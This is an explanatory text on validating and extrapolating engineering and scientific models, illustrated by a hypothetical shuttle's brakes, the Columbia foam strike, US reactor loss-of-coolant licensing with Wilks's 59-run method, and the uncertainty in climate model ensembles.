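At 10 m/s the equation's prediction was 0.5 m short of the measured mean of 10.5 m. At least three faults could each explain the whole difference. The brakes might engage 0.05 s late, which adds distance in proportion to speed. They might be slightly weaker than the test rig indicated, at 4.76 m/s² instead of 5, which adds 5 per cent to the distance at every speed. Or they might *fade*, losing grip as they heat up. The heat from a stop grows with the square of the speed, so fade that adds 5 per cent at 10 m/s could add 20 per cent at 20 m/s.

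| Explanation | 5 m/s | 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equation alone | 2.50 m | 10.0 m | 22.5 m | 40 m |
| Brake delay of 0.05 s | 2.75 m | 10.5 m | 23.3 m | 41 m |
| Weaker brake | 2.63 m | 10.5 m | 23.6 m | 42 m |
| Fade | 2.53 m | 10.5 m | 25.0 m | 48 m |

The shuttle stops 3 or 4 m before the obstacle if the explanation is a delay or a weaker brake, but hits it if the explanation is brake fade. More stops from 10 m/s would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same stopping distance of 10.5 m.

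To tell fading brakes from weaker ones, the engineer needs evidence about the mechanism. At 15 m/s, fading brakes would need about 1.4 m more to stop the shuttle than weaker ones, a difference that ten stops should easily reveal. Recording the speed during each stop would also help, since fading brakes slow the shuttle less and less as they heat up. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend running some experiments in conditions where the model is probably not accurate enough, to find out where it stops being reliable.

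They also warn that no general method exists for measuring how close a new case is to the tested ones. For example, some brake pads might suddenly lose their grip above a temperature they reach only at 18 m/s, even though the step from 15 to 20 m/s looks small.

### Correcting the model at the source of its error

An engineer might correct the predicted stopping distance directly, by adding a discrepancy term like Kennedy and O'Hagan's. From the ten stops, the engineer can estimate that the correction at 10 m/s is about 0.5 m. There are no measurements at 20 m/s, so the correction there depends on what the engineer assumes. A constant half metre gives 40.5 m, a constant percentage gives 42 m, and a Gaussian process centred on zero moves back towards the uncorrected 40 m, with a wider error band.

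Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues (2014), in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities*, make the same objection in general terms. Nobody can calibrate or test a correction to a quantity that nobody has measured. They propose moving the correction inside the model. Many physical models combine a theory that nobody doubts in the circumstances, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable "embedded models", such as a formula for how a material deforms. They write this as:

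R(u, τ; r) = 0

Here R is the reliable theory, u the state of the system, r the conditions, and τ a quantity that the embedded model supplies. The analyst replaces τ with τₘ + εₘ, the embedded model's value plus a random error. The error then propagates through the reliable theory to every output, measured or unmeasured.

For the shuttle, the reliable theory is Newton's law of motion, and the embedded model is the assumption that the brakes always slow it at 5 m/s². Oliver and colleagues allow the combined model to be used outside its tested range, but not the embedded model. The engineer therefore needs to know how hard the brakes grip at the temperatures they reach in a stop from 20 m/s, and can measure that on a rig. The engineer can then use Newton's law to predict the stop, extrapolating to a higher speed but staying within the range of brake temperatures tested.

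The analyst calibrates the model, then checks that it could plausibly have produced all the data, given its uncertainties. The analyst must also judge whether the tests were demanding enough to support the prediction. The shuttle's tests would fail this last check, because brake fade could determine the outcome at 20 m/s and the stops from 10 m/s hardly heated the brakes.

Oliver and colleagues also discuss an older check by Babuška and colleagues, in which the analyst calibrates the model separately on each experiment and compares the resulting predictions. If the shuttle's brakes fade, an engineer who fits the deceleration to stops from 5 m/s will predict a stopping distance of 40.5 m from 20 m/s, and one who fits it to stops from 10 m/s will predict 42 m. The shuttle actually needs 48 m, but the check misses the problem because the difference between the predictions seems not to matter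 when both are well under 45 m. Oliver and colleagues object instead that the check assumes the analyst can always adjust the model to fit any single experiment, which is untrue of many engineering models.

Their own method fails if the analyst attributes the error to the wrong part of the model. For example, if the wheels lock at high speed, the tyres' grip on the road sets the deceleration, so even a perfect model of the brakes doesn't help predict it. The method also needs a theory that can be trusted in the new conditions. Oberkampf and colleagues say that for most models of economies or military conflicts, nobody can meaningfully assess predictive accuracy except very close to the calibration data.

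### Testing the parts and then the whole

The rig test of the brakes is part of a *validation hierarchy*. Oberkampf and colleagues describe one with four tiers. From lowest to highest, they are unit problems, benchmark cases, real subsystems and the complete system. A unit problem involves a simple shape and a single physical process, and a benchmark case combines several processes in specially built hardware. In their example, a hypersonic cruise missile, one unit problem is smooth airflow over a simple body, and a benchmark case adds a protective coating that wears away in the heat. The shuttle's tiers could be a brake pad pressed against a hot disc, a whole wheel and brake on a rig, the complete braking system, and the vehicle on a track.

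Oliver and colleagues recommend calibrating embedded models on simple tests, which are cheap, numerous and well controlled. More complex tests are fewer and less precise, so they are better used to check whether the calibrated parts work together. Tests of the complete system are especially valuable because they can reveal something nobody thought to model.

The hierarchy works less well when the parts strongly affect one another. As the shuttle brakes, its weight shifts forwards, so the front brakes may do more work and become hotter than they did on the rig. The combined prediction could then be wrong even if each component model is accurate. Oberkampf and colleagues acknowledge that the approach assumes confidence in the parts adds up to confidence in the whole. They consider the inference from one tier to the next strong for smooth flow but weak for turbulent combustion or fracture.

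### Scaling and added margin

*Scaling analysis* means working out which combinations of quantities govern a result, so that a test in one set of conditions can represent another. A stop from 20 m/s puts four times as much heat into the brakes as a stop from 10 m/s, so the crew could get the brakes nearly as hot by making four stops from 10 m/s in quick succession. If the brakes fade, the fourth stop should be clearly longer than the first.

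This works only if the engineer knows everything that matters and matches all of it in the test. The four stops do not match everything, because some heat escapes between them and the pads never rub against the discs as fast as they would at 20 m/s. Reactor engineers have the same problem with scaled-down test facilities.

When the mechanism remains in doubt, the operator can add a margin, but its size should depend on how large the error could become in the new conditions. An engineer who doubled the 5 per cent error found at 10 m/s would predict a stopping distance of 44 m at 20 m/s and approve the road, although fading brakes need 48 m. The operator could instead limit the shuttle to 19 m/s, where even fading brakes would stop it in about 43 m. That limit allows for the three known explanations and some scatter, but perhaps not for a fourth explanation that nobody has thought of.

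Engineers sometimes rely on a safety margin they believe is already in the model. They call a model *conservative* if its errors are on the safe side, for example if it predicts longer stops than the vehicle makes. But a model that is conservative throughout its tested range may not be conservative outside it.

### The foam strike on Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage would let in hot gas during re-entry.

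The report of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) describes how they did it. An engineer at Boeing used Crater, a formula for how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the spacecraft's underside. In Crater, the depth is proportional to:

d × (L/d)^0.45 × (V − V*)^(2/3)

Here L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, V is the part of its speed directed into the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. Other factors allow for the density of the debris and the density and strength of the tile. Engineers had adapted the formula from a 1966 equation for micrometeoroid impacts and compared it with tests on single tiles. They normally used it on launch day to assess small pieces of ice.

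| Property of the debris | Crater's tested limits | Columbia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 |

The shape, density and speed of the foam were within the limits. But its diameter was three times the maximum, and its volume was 400 times that of the largest test projectile. NASA had never tested larger debris because nobody believed it could hit the spacecraft.

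Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result for two reasons. Crater had overestimated the depth of the holes in tests with small projectiles, so the engineers regarded it as conservative. It also left out the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The engineers concluded that this layer would stop the foam, but they had no theory or experiment to show that it would stop such a large piece.

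The leading edge of the wing was made of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC) panels, which needed a separate analysis. The analysts used a similar formula that engineers had calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that the foam would not penetrate at that angle. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this extrapolation, but nobody analysed the panels further.

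Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. According to the board's report, quoted by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause was a breach in the leading edge of the left wing. In a test that July, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at an RCC panel at 237 m/s. It made a hole 400 mm across, Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, and the extent of the damage surprised the testers.

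Both formulas had predicted possible penetration, but the engineers argued the predictions away. Powers (2009), in *Verification, Validation, and Scientific Computing*, instead blames "a bad physics model" for leading a decision-maker to think the astronauts were in no danger. According to Today, later tests confirmed the engineers' predictions of tile damage, but the engineers had no test data to support their confidence in the RCC panels.

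The board notes that Crater's precision outside its tested limits is unknown. The alarming prediction was therefore not good evidence that the foam had gone through the tiles, but the engineers also had no good reason to replace it with a milder one. In both analyses, they corrected an extrapolated result by extrapolating again from the same small tests.

The engineers knew they needed better evidence and asked for images of the wing in orbit. Managers declined to obtain them and wanted proof that the spacecraft was unsafe, which the engineers could not provide without the images. The managers later heard a summary that called Crater the "official evaluation tool". The summary mentioned uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit, but not that the debris was hundreds of times larger than anything in Crater's tests.

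The board concluded that the engineers should have given managers a quantified range of uncertainty. Because the tests had used only small projectiles, a realistic range would probably have included both repairable damage and a hole in the wing, which would have been a strong reason to get the images.

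## Licensing a reactor safety calculation

Like the engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia, reactor engineers have to extrapolate from smaller tests, because nobody will break the main pipe of a working power plant to see whether the core stays cool. In the United States, a plant's licence depends partly on the result of that extrapolation.

### The accident and its limits

Most power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel. In a *loss-of-coolant accident* (LOCA), a pipe breaks and water escapes faster than the plant's normal supply can replace it. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so an emergency cooling system has to get water back to it quickly.

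The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, giving off hydrogen and heat, and the heat speeds up the reaction. The reaction also makes the metal brittle, so the tubes may shatter when cold water reaches them, and a heap of broken fuel is harder to cool than intact rods.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.46, therefore limits the calculated results of such an accident:

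| Calculated result | Limit |
|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2200 °F (1204 °C) |
| Oxidation of the cladding | 17% of its thickness at any point |
| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what the cladding around the fuel could produce |
| Shape of the core | Still possible to cool |
| Long-term temperature | Acceptably low for as long as decay heat requires |

The operator must run the calculation for enough pipe breaks, of different sizes and in different places, to be confident of including the worst. The sizes range up to a complete break of the largest pipe, with water pouring from both ends.

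The regulation applies to an *evaluation model*, which it defines as the computer programs together with the assumptions, parameter values and procedures for handling inputs and outputs.

### Prescribed pessimism or a stated uncertainty

An operator can choose between two kinds of evaluation model. The older kind follows Appendix K, a 1974 list of required and acceptable features. Several of these features make the accident look worse than engineers expect. For example, the analyst must assume 20 per cent more decay heat than a 1971 draft standard gives, and leave out any emergency water injected while escaping steam could still sweep it out through the break. The operator does not have to estimate the uncertainty in the result, because the pessimistic assumptions are meant to cover it.

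Since 1988, the operator has been able to calculate the accident realistically instead, an approach engineers call *best estimate plus uncertainty*. The analyst must then compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in the method and its inputs, and show a "high level of probability" that the results would stay within the limits. The regulation does not quantify "high", but guidance from 1989 accepts 95 per cent.

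The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the second route because experiments and better codes since 1974 had shown that Appendix K calculations considerably overestimated the temperatures. Some operators had to limit their reactors' power to keep a calculated temperature below 2200 °F, with little benefit to safety.

Suppose an Appendix K calculation gives a peak of 2150 °F, while a realistic one gives 1700 °F with an upper bound of 1950 °F. The realistic calculation leaves a margin of 250 °F below the 2200 °F limit instead of 50 °F, and the operator could use some of it to run the reactor at higher power. But the analyst has also removed pessimistic assumptions that might have compensated for an overlooked error, so the uncertainty estimate has to be good.

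### From a pipe break to a set of tests

The NRC then had to show that somebody could make such an estimate. In 1989 a group working for the agency published the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU) procedure in report NUREG/CR-5249 and demonstrated it on a large pipe break. The procedure has 14 steps in three parts.

In the first part, the team specifies the accident and the plant, ranks the physical processes involved, and freezes one version of the code for the duration of the assessment. The team then checks the documentation to see whether the code's equations cover the important processes.

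The second part compares the code with experiments. The team selects the tests and decides how finely to divide the plant into computational cells. It divides the test facilities in a similar way, since accuracy found with one arrangement of cells may not hold for another. The comparisons give ranges for the code's errors, and the team considers separately whether those errors would change in a full-size plant.

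In the third part, the team adds the uncertainty in the plant's condition, such as its power when the pipe breaks. It then runs the plant model with different inputs and combines the results into a total uncertainty for the peak temperature.

Engineers now call the ranking from the first part a *phenomena identification and ranking table*, or PIRT. Experts divide the accident into phases and rate each process by its effect on the quantity of interest. For a large break, highly ranked processes include the following:

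| Phase | What happens | Important processes |
|---|---|---|
| Blowdown | Pressure falls and water escapes | Heat stored in the fuel, flow through the break |
| Refill | Emergency water fills the bottom of the vessel | Steam carrying that water out through the break |
| Reflood | Water rises through the hot core | Heat transfer from the cladding to steam and droplets |

The ranking keeps the work manageable because only the processes near the top need detailed tests and carefully justified error ranges. But it relies on expert judgement, and if the experts leave a process out, the team will neither test it nor allow for it.

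The tests form a validation hierarchy, from single heated tubes to scale models of the whole cooling system. LOFT, a 50 MW test reactor in Idaho, had a real nuclear core but was many times smaller than a commercial plant. Designers of scaled-down facilities often keep the plant's full height and reduce the cross-section, so that gravity drives the water as it would in the plant and events take about the same time.

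A test vessel with the full height of the plant's vessel but a hundredth of its cross-section has a tenth of its diameter, so each litre of water touches ten times as much wall. The hot metal then heats the water far more than it would in the plant.

Tests at a full-scale facility in Mannheim, Germany, showed how much a model's size can affect its results. The facility had the ring-shaped gap through which emergency water runs down inside the reactor vessel, but no nuclear core. In small models, rising steam tended to hold the water back all the way round the gap. At full size, the steam escaped mainly on the side near the broken pipe, while water ran down on the other side. The small models had underestimated how much water would get down, but nobody could have been sure of that from the small models alone.

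In 2005 the NRC extended the approach to other accidents and transients in Regulatory Guide 1.203. CSAU starts with an existing code, whereas under the guide the developer first determines what an evaluation model for the accident must be able to do. The developer then assembles the test data, builds the model and assesses whether it is adequate. The guide has 20 steps, but allows less work for a small change to an established model than for a new one.

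### Why 59 runs are enough

The CSAU team ran the code a limited number of times, fitted a simple formula to the results and sampled the formula thousands of times. This works only when few inputs are uncertain, because each additional input requires more runs to fit the formula. In the 1990s, analysts at the German safety organisation GRS promoted an alternative that avoids this restriction by using a result the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

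The analyst gives each uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a value from each at random, runs the code, and repeats this n times. Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. The analyst does not know T₉₅, but any single run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one run reaches T₉₅ or exceeds it is therefore:

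1 − 0.95ⁿ

The probability that at least one run reaches the 95th-percentile temperature, T₉₅, is 0.949 for 58 runs and 0.952 for 59. After 59 runs, the analyst can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the highest temperature is at least as high as T₉₅. Engineers call this a one-sided 95/95 statement. If the highest of the 59 temperatures is below 2200 °F, the calculation meets the temperature limit.

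The derivation makes no assumption about the shape of the temperature distribution, and 59 runs are enough however many uncertain inputs the model has. If each run takes an hour, the full set takes about two and a half days, far less than nested sampling would.

The price is a noisy estimate. The highest of 59 results has a 45 per cent chance of lying above the 99th percentile, so an unlucky draw can cost the operator margin that the plant really has. The analyst can reduce this risk by making more runs and using the second-highest result, or one further down. The confidence that the kth-highest of n results is at least T₉₅ is:

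1 − Σ C(n, j) × 0.05ʲ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to k − 1

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from n. The smallest samples that give 95 per cent confidence are:

| Result used as the upper bound | Runs needed | Average share of possible results below it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59 | 98.3% |
| Second-highest | 93 | 97.9% |
| Third-highest | 124 | 97.6% |
| Fourth-highest | 153 | 97.4% |
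| Fifth-highest | 181 | 97.3% |

The analyst must choose the row before making any runs. Suppose the true chance of exceeding 2200 °F is 5 per cent, the limit of what the test should accept. One set of 59 runs then has a 4.8 per cent chance of containing no run above 2200 °F. An analyst who draws a fresh set after each failure has a 39 per cent chance of getting a clean set within ten attempts, and could then submit only that set.

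The regulation also limits oxidation and hydrogen. If all 59 runs meet all three numerical limits, the analyst can state at the 95/95 level that the plant would meet them together. The analyst needs 124 runs to report an upper bound for each quantity with 95 per cent confidence that all three bounds hold jointly.

### What the statement leaves out

Wilks's formula concerns the results the code would give if the analyst ran it an unlimited number of times with inputs drawn from the chosen distributions. It cannot show whether the distributions or the code are right.

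If the calculated peak averages 1800 °F and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 °F, T₉₅ is about 1965 °F. If the analyst chose narrower input ranges that halved the standard deviation, T₉₅ would be about 1880 °F. Fifty-nine runs would support a 95/95 statement in either case, but only the test data can show which ranges are justified.

Suppose the code leaves out a process that would raise the temperature by 300 °F. With the wider ranges, the real T₉₅ would be about 2265 °F, above the limit, while the calculated one would still be 1965 °F. More runs would only estimate the wrong figure more precisely. Analysts can allow for known weaknesses in the equations by varying a multiplier on, say, the rate of heat transfer, but they cannot do this for a process nobody has thought of.

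The 95 per cent is also not a frequency, because the sample usually mixes aleatory uncertainty, such as the reactor's power at the moment of the break, with epistemic uncertainty about the physics. If the analyst also draws the size of the break at random, many runs may involve breaks that leave the core easy to cool. The 95 per cent then applies to the whole mixture of breaks, although the regulation requires assurance about the most severe ones.

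### One test and many teams

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency ran an exercise called BEMUSE for most of the 2000s to examine how much the analyst's choices matter. More than ten teams from several countries calculated the same experiment, the large-break test L2-5 in LOFT, and put uncertainty bands around their results. They later did the same for a hypothetical large break at the Zion power plant in Illinois, for which no measurements existed. Most teams used Wilks's formula.

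Some teams' bands for the peak temperature were much wider than others'. Differences between codes explained only part of this, because teams using the same code also disagreed. Each team had decided for itself which inputs were uncertain and by how much, and the organisers considered these choices a main cause of the spread. The teams also differed in their codes and in how they divided up the plant, so nobody can say exactly how much of the spread came from the users.

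The organisers recommended more than the minimum number of runs when a result comes close to a regulatory limit. Extra runs reduce sampling noise but not the disagreement over input ranges. In a follow-up exercise, PREMIUM, teams were asked to derive the ranges for reflood from experimental data instead of judgement, and their results still differed considerably.

BEMUSE is a good argument for the regulation's broad definition of an evaluation model. If the NRC approved only the code, two competent users could get quite different margins from it. A written procedure that fixes the input ranges and the cell layout leaves users much less freedom, though the ranges could still be wrong.

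### Errors in an approved model

Operators sometimes find an error in an evaluation model after the NRC has accepted it. They must estimate the error's effect on the peak cladding temperature and report it at least once a year. An error or change is *significant* if it alters the temperature by more than 50 °F (28 °C). The operator then has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action.

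Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators must add up errors and changes without regard to sign. If one correction raises the temperature by 30 °F and another lowers it by 30 °F, the net change is zero, but the total is 60 °F and the operator has to report it within 30 days. The rule thus catches errors that cancel, like those in the shuttle model.

If a correction pushes a result over one of the limits, the operator must propose immediate steps to bring the plant or the calculation back into compliance.

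### A petition about escaping fuel

In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to abolish the limits on temperature and oxidation. He argued that they no longer keep the core easy to cool once fuel has reached moderate or high *burnup*, the energy the reactor has extracted from it. During a LOCA, a hot tube can swell and burst before it becomes brittle. High-burnup pellets tend to crumble, and the fragments can escape through the opening. Meyer proposed limiting the share of rods that burst to 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one.

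The NRC rejected the petition in July 2025, but its decision, *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025), concedes much of the factual case. The agency agrees that the limits prevent brittle failure but not bursting. It expects some fuel to escape in a LOCA and agrees that current analyses ignore this. It also acknowledges that calculations of temperature and oxidation in the swollen part of a rod have large uncertainties, but maintains that analysts can do them conservatively.

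In the NRC's studies, 1 to 3 per cent of the core's fuel might escape in a large break at the burnups the agency currently allows. The NRC considers this too little to threaten cooling on a large scale, but accepts that higher burnups could. It found no technical basis for Meyer's limits of 1 and 10 per cent. He had cited Germany as a precedent, but the German limits on burst rods exist to contain radioactivity, and Germany also limits temperature and oxidation.

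The NRC was right that Meyer had not justified his numbers. Bursting differs from shattering, and a limit on burst rods would not obviously prevent both. But the dispute shows how an analysis can meet a 95/95 criterion for peak temperature and still miss something that affects cooling. The temperature limit is a proxy for the core staying in place, and even a precise calculation of peak temperature does not account for fuel that has left its cladding.

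The NRC gave procedural as well as technical reasons for the denial. It preferred a risk-informed approach to emergency cooling over the fixed limits Meyer proposed, and it had already begun work on rules for more highly enriched fuel. In an earlier attempt to rewrite 10 CFR 50.46, the staff sent the commissioners a draft final rule in 2016, and the commissioners did not return it until 2024. The agency plans to finish the enrichment rules before deciding whether to take that draft further.

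### The 2026 licensing proposal

Those enrichment rules became part of a much larger proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which responds to a May 2025 presidential order to revise the agency's regulations. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal is just over 550 pages long, appeared in the Federal Register on 16 July and was open for comment until 31 August.

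One part would sort accidents by how often the event that starts them is likely to occur. The thresholds are in a draft guide, DG-1454, described in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of safety experts.

| Frequency of the starting event, per reactor per year | Analysis under the draft guide |
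|---|---|
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Traditional conservative methods |
| From 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Best-estimate methods with key uncertainties evaluated |
| Below 1 in a million | None, unless another regulation requires it |

The analyst would use the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on an event's frequency to place it in the first two categories. An event with a best estimate of 1 in 20,000 and an upper bound of 1 in 5,000 would therefore need the conservative analysis. Poor data put the operator at a disadvantage because they raise the upper bound, whereas in some validation metrics poor data carry no such disadvantage.

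The thresholds would not by themselves determine how to analyse a LOCA, because a guide cannot override a regulation. 10 CFR 50.46 currently requires operators to consider a complete break of the largest pipe, however rare, and lets them analyse it realistically.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the overall approach viable but asked for changes. It suggested adding limits on the consequences of accidents within each category, since risk depends on consequences as well as frequency. It also warned of confusion with an existing licensing method that counts whole sequences of events instead of starting events and uses different cut-offs. It doubted that compliance with rules written for large water-cooled reactors would automatically give new designs enough layers of protection.

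The proposal also covers the models themselves. At present, an operator who departs from a method described in the plant's safety report generally needs a licence amendment, unless the results are "conservative or essentially the same" or the NRC has already approved the new method for that use. The NRC thinks this requirement discourages operators from adopting more accurate tools.

Under a proposed section, 10 CFR 50.221, an operator could set up a programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. If the NRC approved the programme for a method, the operator could later change that method without new approval, provided the new version met the programme's credibility criteria. The effort would have to match the risk from the model, as in ASME's standard for medical devices. The NRC cites the FDA's guidance on model credibility as the most prominent example of this shift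 from reviewing models to reviewing the process behind them.

The agency and its committee disagree about who would benefit. The NRC expects the programme to be particularly useful for new reactor designs, because developers could improve their models as operating data came in, without repeated full reviews. The committee thinks the programme would attract companies with long operating experience and plenty of test data, but that developers of new designs might struggle to use it. It also thinks the draft guidance is written largely for existing plants.

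The committee has the stronger case for a design's first licence. A new design has few measurements when the NRC must first decide whether it is safe, and a programme that specifies how to compare a model with measurements cannot supply them. The NRC's argument becomes more convincing after some years of operation. Even then, ordinary operation provides little information about a large pipe break, so the scaled tests would still have to provide most of the evidence for a LOCA model.

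The proposal was apparently still pending in October 2026, when ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called a narrower rule the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the presidential order. In November the NRC issued final rules on hearings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, and on the role of the safety committee, according to a news item listed with Nuclear News' *NRC to make sweeping changes to fuel cycle regs* (2026).

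The October rule lets developers support a commercial application with analyses and test data from reactors demonstrated for the Department of Energy or the Department of War. ExecutiveGov notes that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards between the demonstration reactor and the commercial plant that could affect safety. If the commercial plant is larger than the demonstration reactor, those differences would include the effects of scale.

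## Drawing projections from many climate models

Climate scientists have only one Earth, and the conditions they want to predict lie decades ahead. They cannot experiment on a scale model of it, as reactor engineers do to study a break in a plant's main pipe, so they run many computer models and compare the results.

### Testing on the past

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, water and heat between them. Modellers represent clouds and other processes smaller than a cell with simplified formulas, whose parameters they adjust. A *projection* is the climate the model calculates for an assumed course of future emissions.

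Nobody can check a climate projection for 2090 in time to use it, so scientists compare their models with past and present climate instead. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses in this test. Modellers often calibrate a model with the same observations they later use to evaluate it. Errors can also cancel each other out. In one set of recent models, errors in cloud cover partly offset errors in the amount of water in the clouds, so the clouds' effect on radiation looked more accurate than it should have. A model's skill at reproducing past climate also correlates only weakly with the amount of change it projects.

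Old projections provide a better test, because modellers could not tune them to data that did not yet exist. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten were consistent with the observations. Some of the others failed because the modellers had misjudged future emissions, which is not a fault in the physics. The study therefore also compared the warming for a given amount of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. By that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for example, gave too much warming largely because he had assumed more forcing than occurred.

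This record is good evidence that the models get the basic response of global temperature about right. But it covers only that one quantity, and much less warming than some scenarios imply for 2100. It would be little help in predicting how much rain will reach a particular reservoir.

### Scenario, chance and model structure

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, divided the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. *Scenario uncertainty* comes from not knowing future emissions. *Internal variability* is the natural fluctuation of the climate, which can hide or even reverse a warming trend for a decade or so. *Model uncertainty* arises because models respond differently to the same emissions. Climate scientists also call it structural uncertainty, and it is their version of model-form uncertainty.

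Hawkins and Sutton used 15 models and three emissions scenarios. They fitted a smooth curve to each model's temperatures and treated the curve as the model's response to emissions and the wiggles around it as internal variability. The variance between the models' curves gave the model uncertainty, and the variance between the scenario averages gave the scenario uncertainty. The total is then:

total variance = model + internal + scenario

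Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, repeated the calculation with newer models. Their models came from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. For local temperatures averaged over a decade, the 21 models they used from its sixth phase, CMIP6, gave these average shares across the globe:

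| Decade | Internal variability | Model | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

Someone designing a drain to last until 2050 gains little from knowing which emissions scenario will come true, and much more from better models. For a sea wall meant to last until 2090, the emissions scenario matters more. Internal variability does not shrink in degrees, but its share of the total uncertainty falls over time because model and scenario uncertainty grow.

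Each source's share of the uncertainty depends on the quantity and the place. For winter precipitation near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70 per cent of the uncertainty at the end of the century. The shares also depend on the set of models. In the previous phase, CMIP5, model uncertainty accounted for only 14, 26 and 24 per cent in the same three decades. One reason is that the CMIP5 scenarios start to diverge in 2006 and the CMIP6 scenarios in 2015, so by any given decade the CMIP5 scenarios have been diverging for longer.

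The scenarios have no probabilities, so nobody can average them to get a most likely future. The model share measures only how much the models disagree, so an error common to all of them does not appear in the table.

### Three kinds of ensemble

An *initial-condition ensemble* consists of many runs of one model that start from slightly different states. Since every run uses the same equations and emissions, the differences between runs show internal variability, and the average of the runs shows how the model responds to emissions.

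Lehner and colleagues tested the curve-fitting method on seven of these ensembles, with 16 to 100 runs each. They treated the runs of a single model as if they came from different models, so the correct estimate of model uncertainty was zero. But the fitted curves followed some of the random fluctuations in the runs, and the method wrongly attributed part of the total uncertainty to differences between models. This error reached 20 per cent of the total for global temperature and between 10 and 50 per cent, depending on the model, for decadal temperatures over the British Isles.

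In a *perturbed-parameter ensemble*, scientists run one model with different values for uncertain parameters, such as those in its cloud formulas. This shows how much the choice of values affects the projections, but every run uses the same equations and therefore has the same structural faults.

A *multi-model ensemble* combines models from different centres, so it includes some differences in model structure. CMIP is the main example. According to RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, its average usually matches observed climate better than any single model does, because some of the models' individual errors cancel.

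Climate scientists call CMIP an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains the models that centres had available and were willing to run, including several versions of the same model from some centres. A pollster can calculate a margin of error because the people in the poll are a random sample of voters. The CMIP models are not a random sample of possible climate models, so the range of their results is not a confidence interval for the real climate.

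### When thirty models count as three

Suppose each of N models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the error in their average is:

σ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For independent models it would be σ²/N. The ensemble is therefore only as informative as a smaller number of independent models:

effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With 30 models and a correlation of ρ = 0.3 between their errors, the effective number of independent models is 30/9.7, or about 3. Adding more models barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 3.3. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for any set of sources whose errors are related.

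The shared error also does not show up in the spread among the models. If each model's error has a standard deviation of 0.6 °C, the 30 projections will have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 °C, because the shared error moves them all in the same direction. An analyst who assumed independence would divide 0.5 by √30 and report a standard error of 0.09 °C for the average. The true figure is 0.34 °C, nearly four times as large.

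In *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, Pennell and Reichler (2010) tried to count how many of 24 climate models were independent. The models came from CMIP3, an earlier phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. They mapped each model's errors for 35 quantities, including rainfall, cloudiness and temperature at several heights. The average correlation between two models' error maps ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity.

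They then calculated an effective number of models from the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, which show how many separate patterns the errors contain. When they removed the error pattern common to all the models, the 24 models counted as about 7.5 independent ones, or 9 by a second method. With the common pattern left in, the eigenvalue method gave between 3 and 4.

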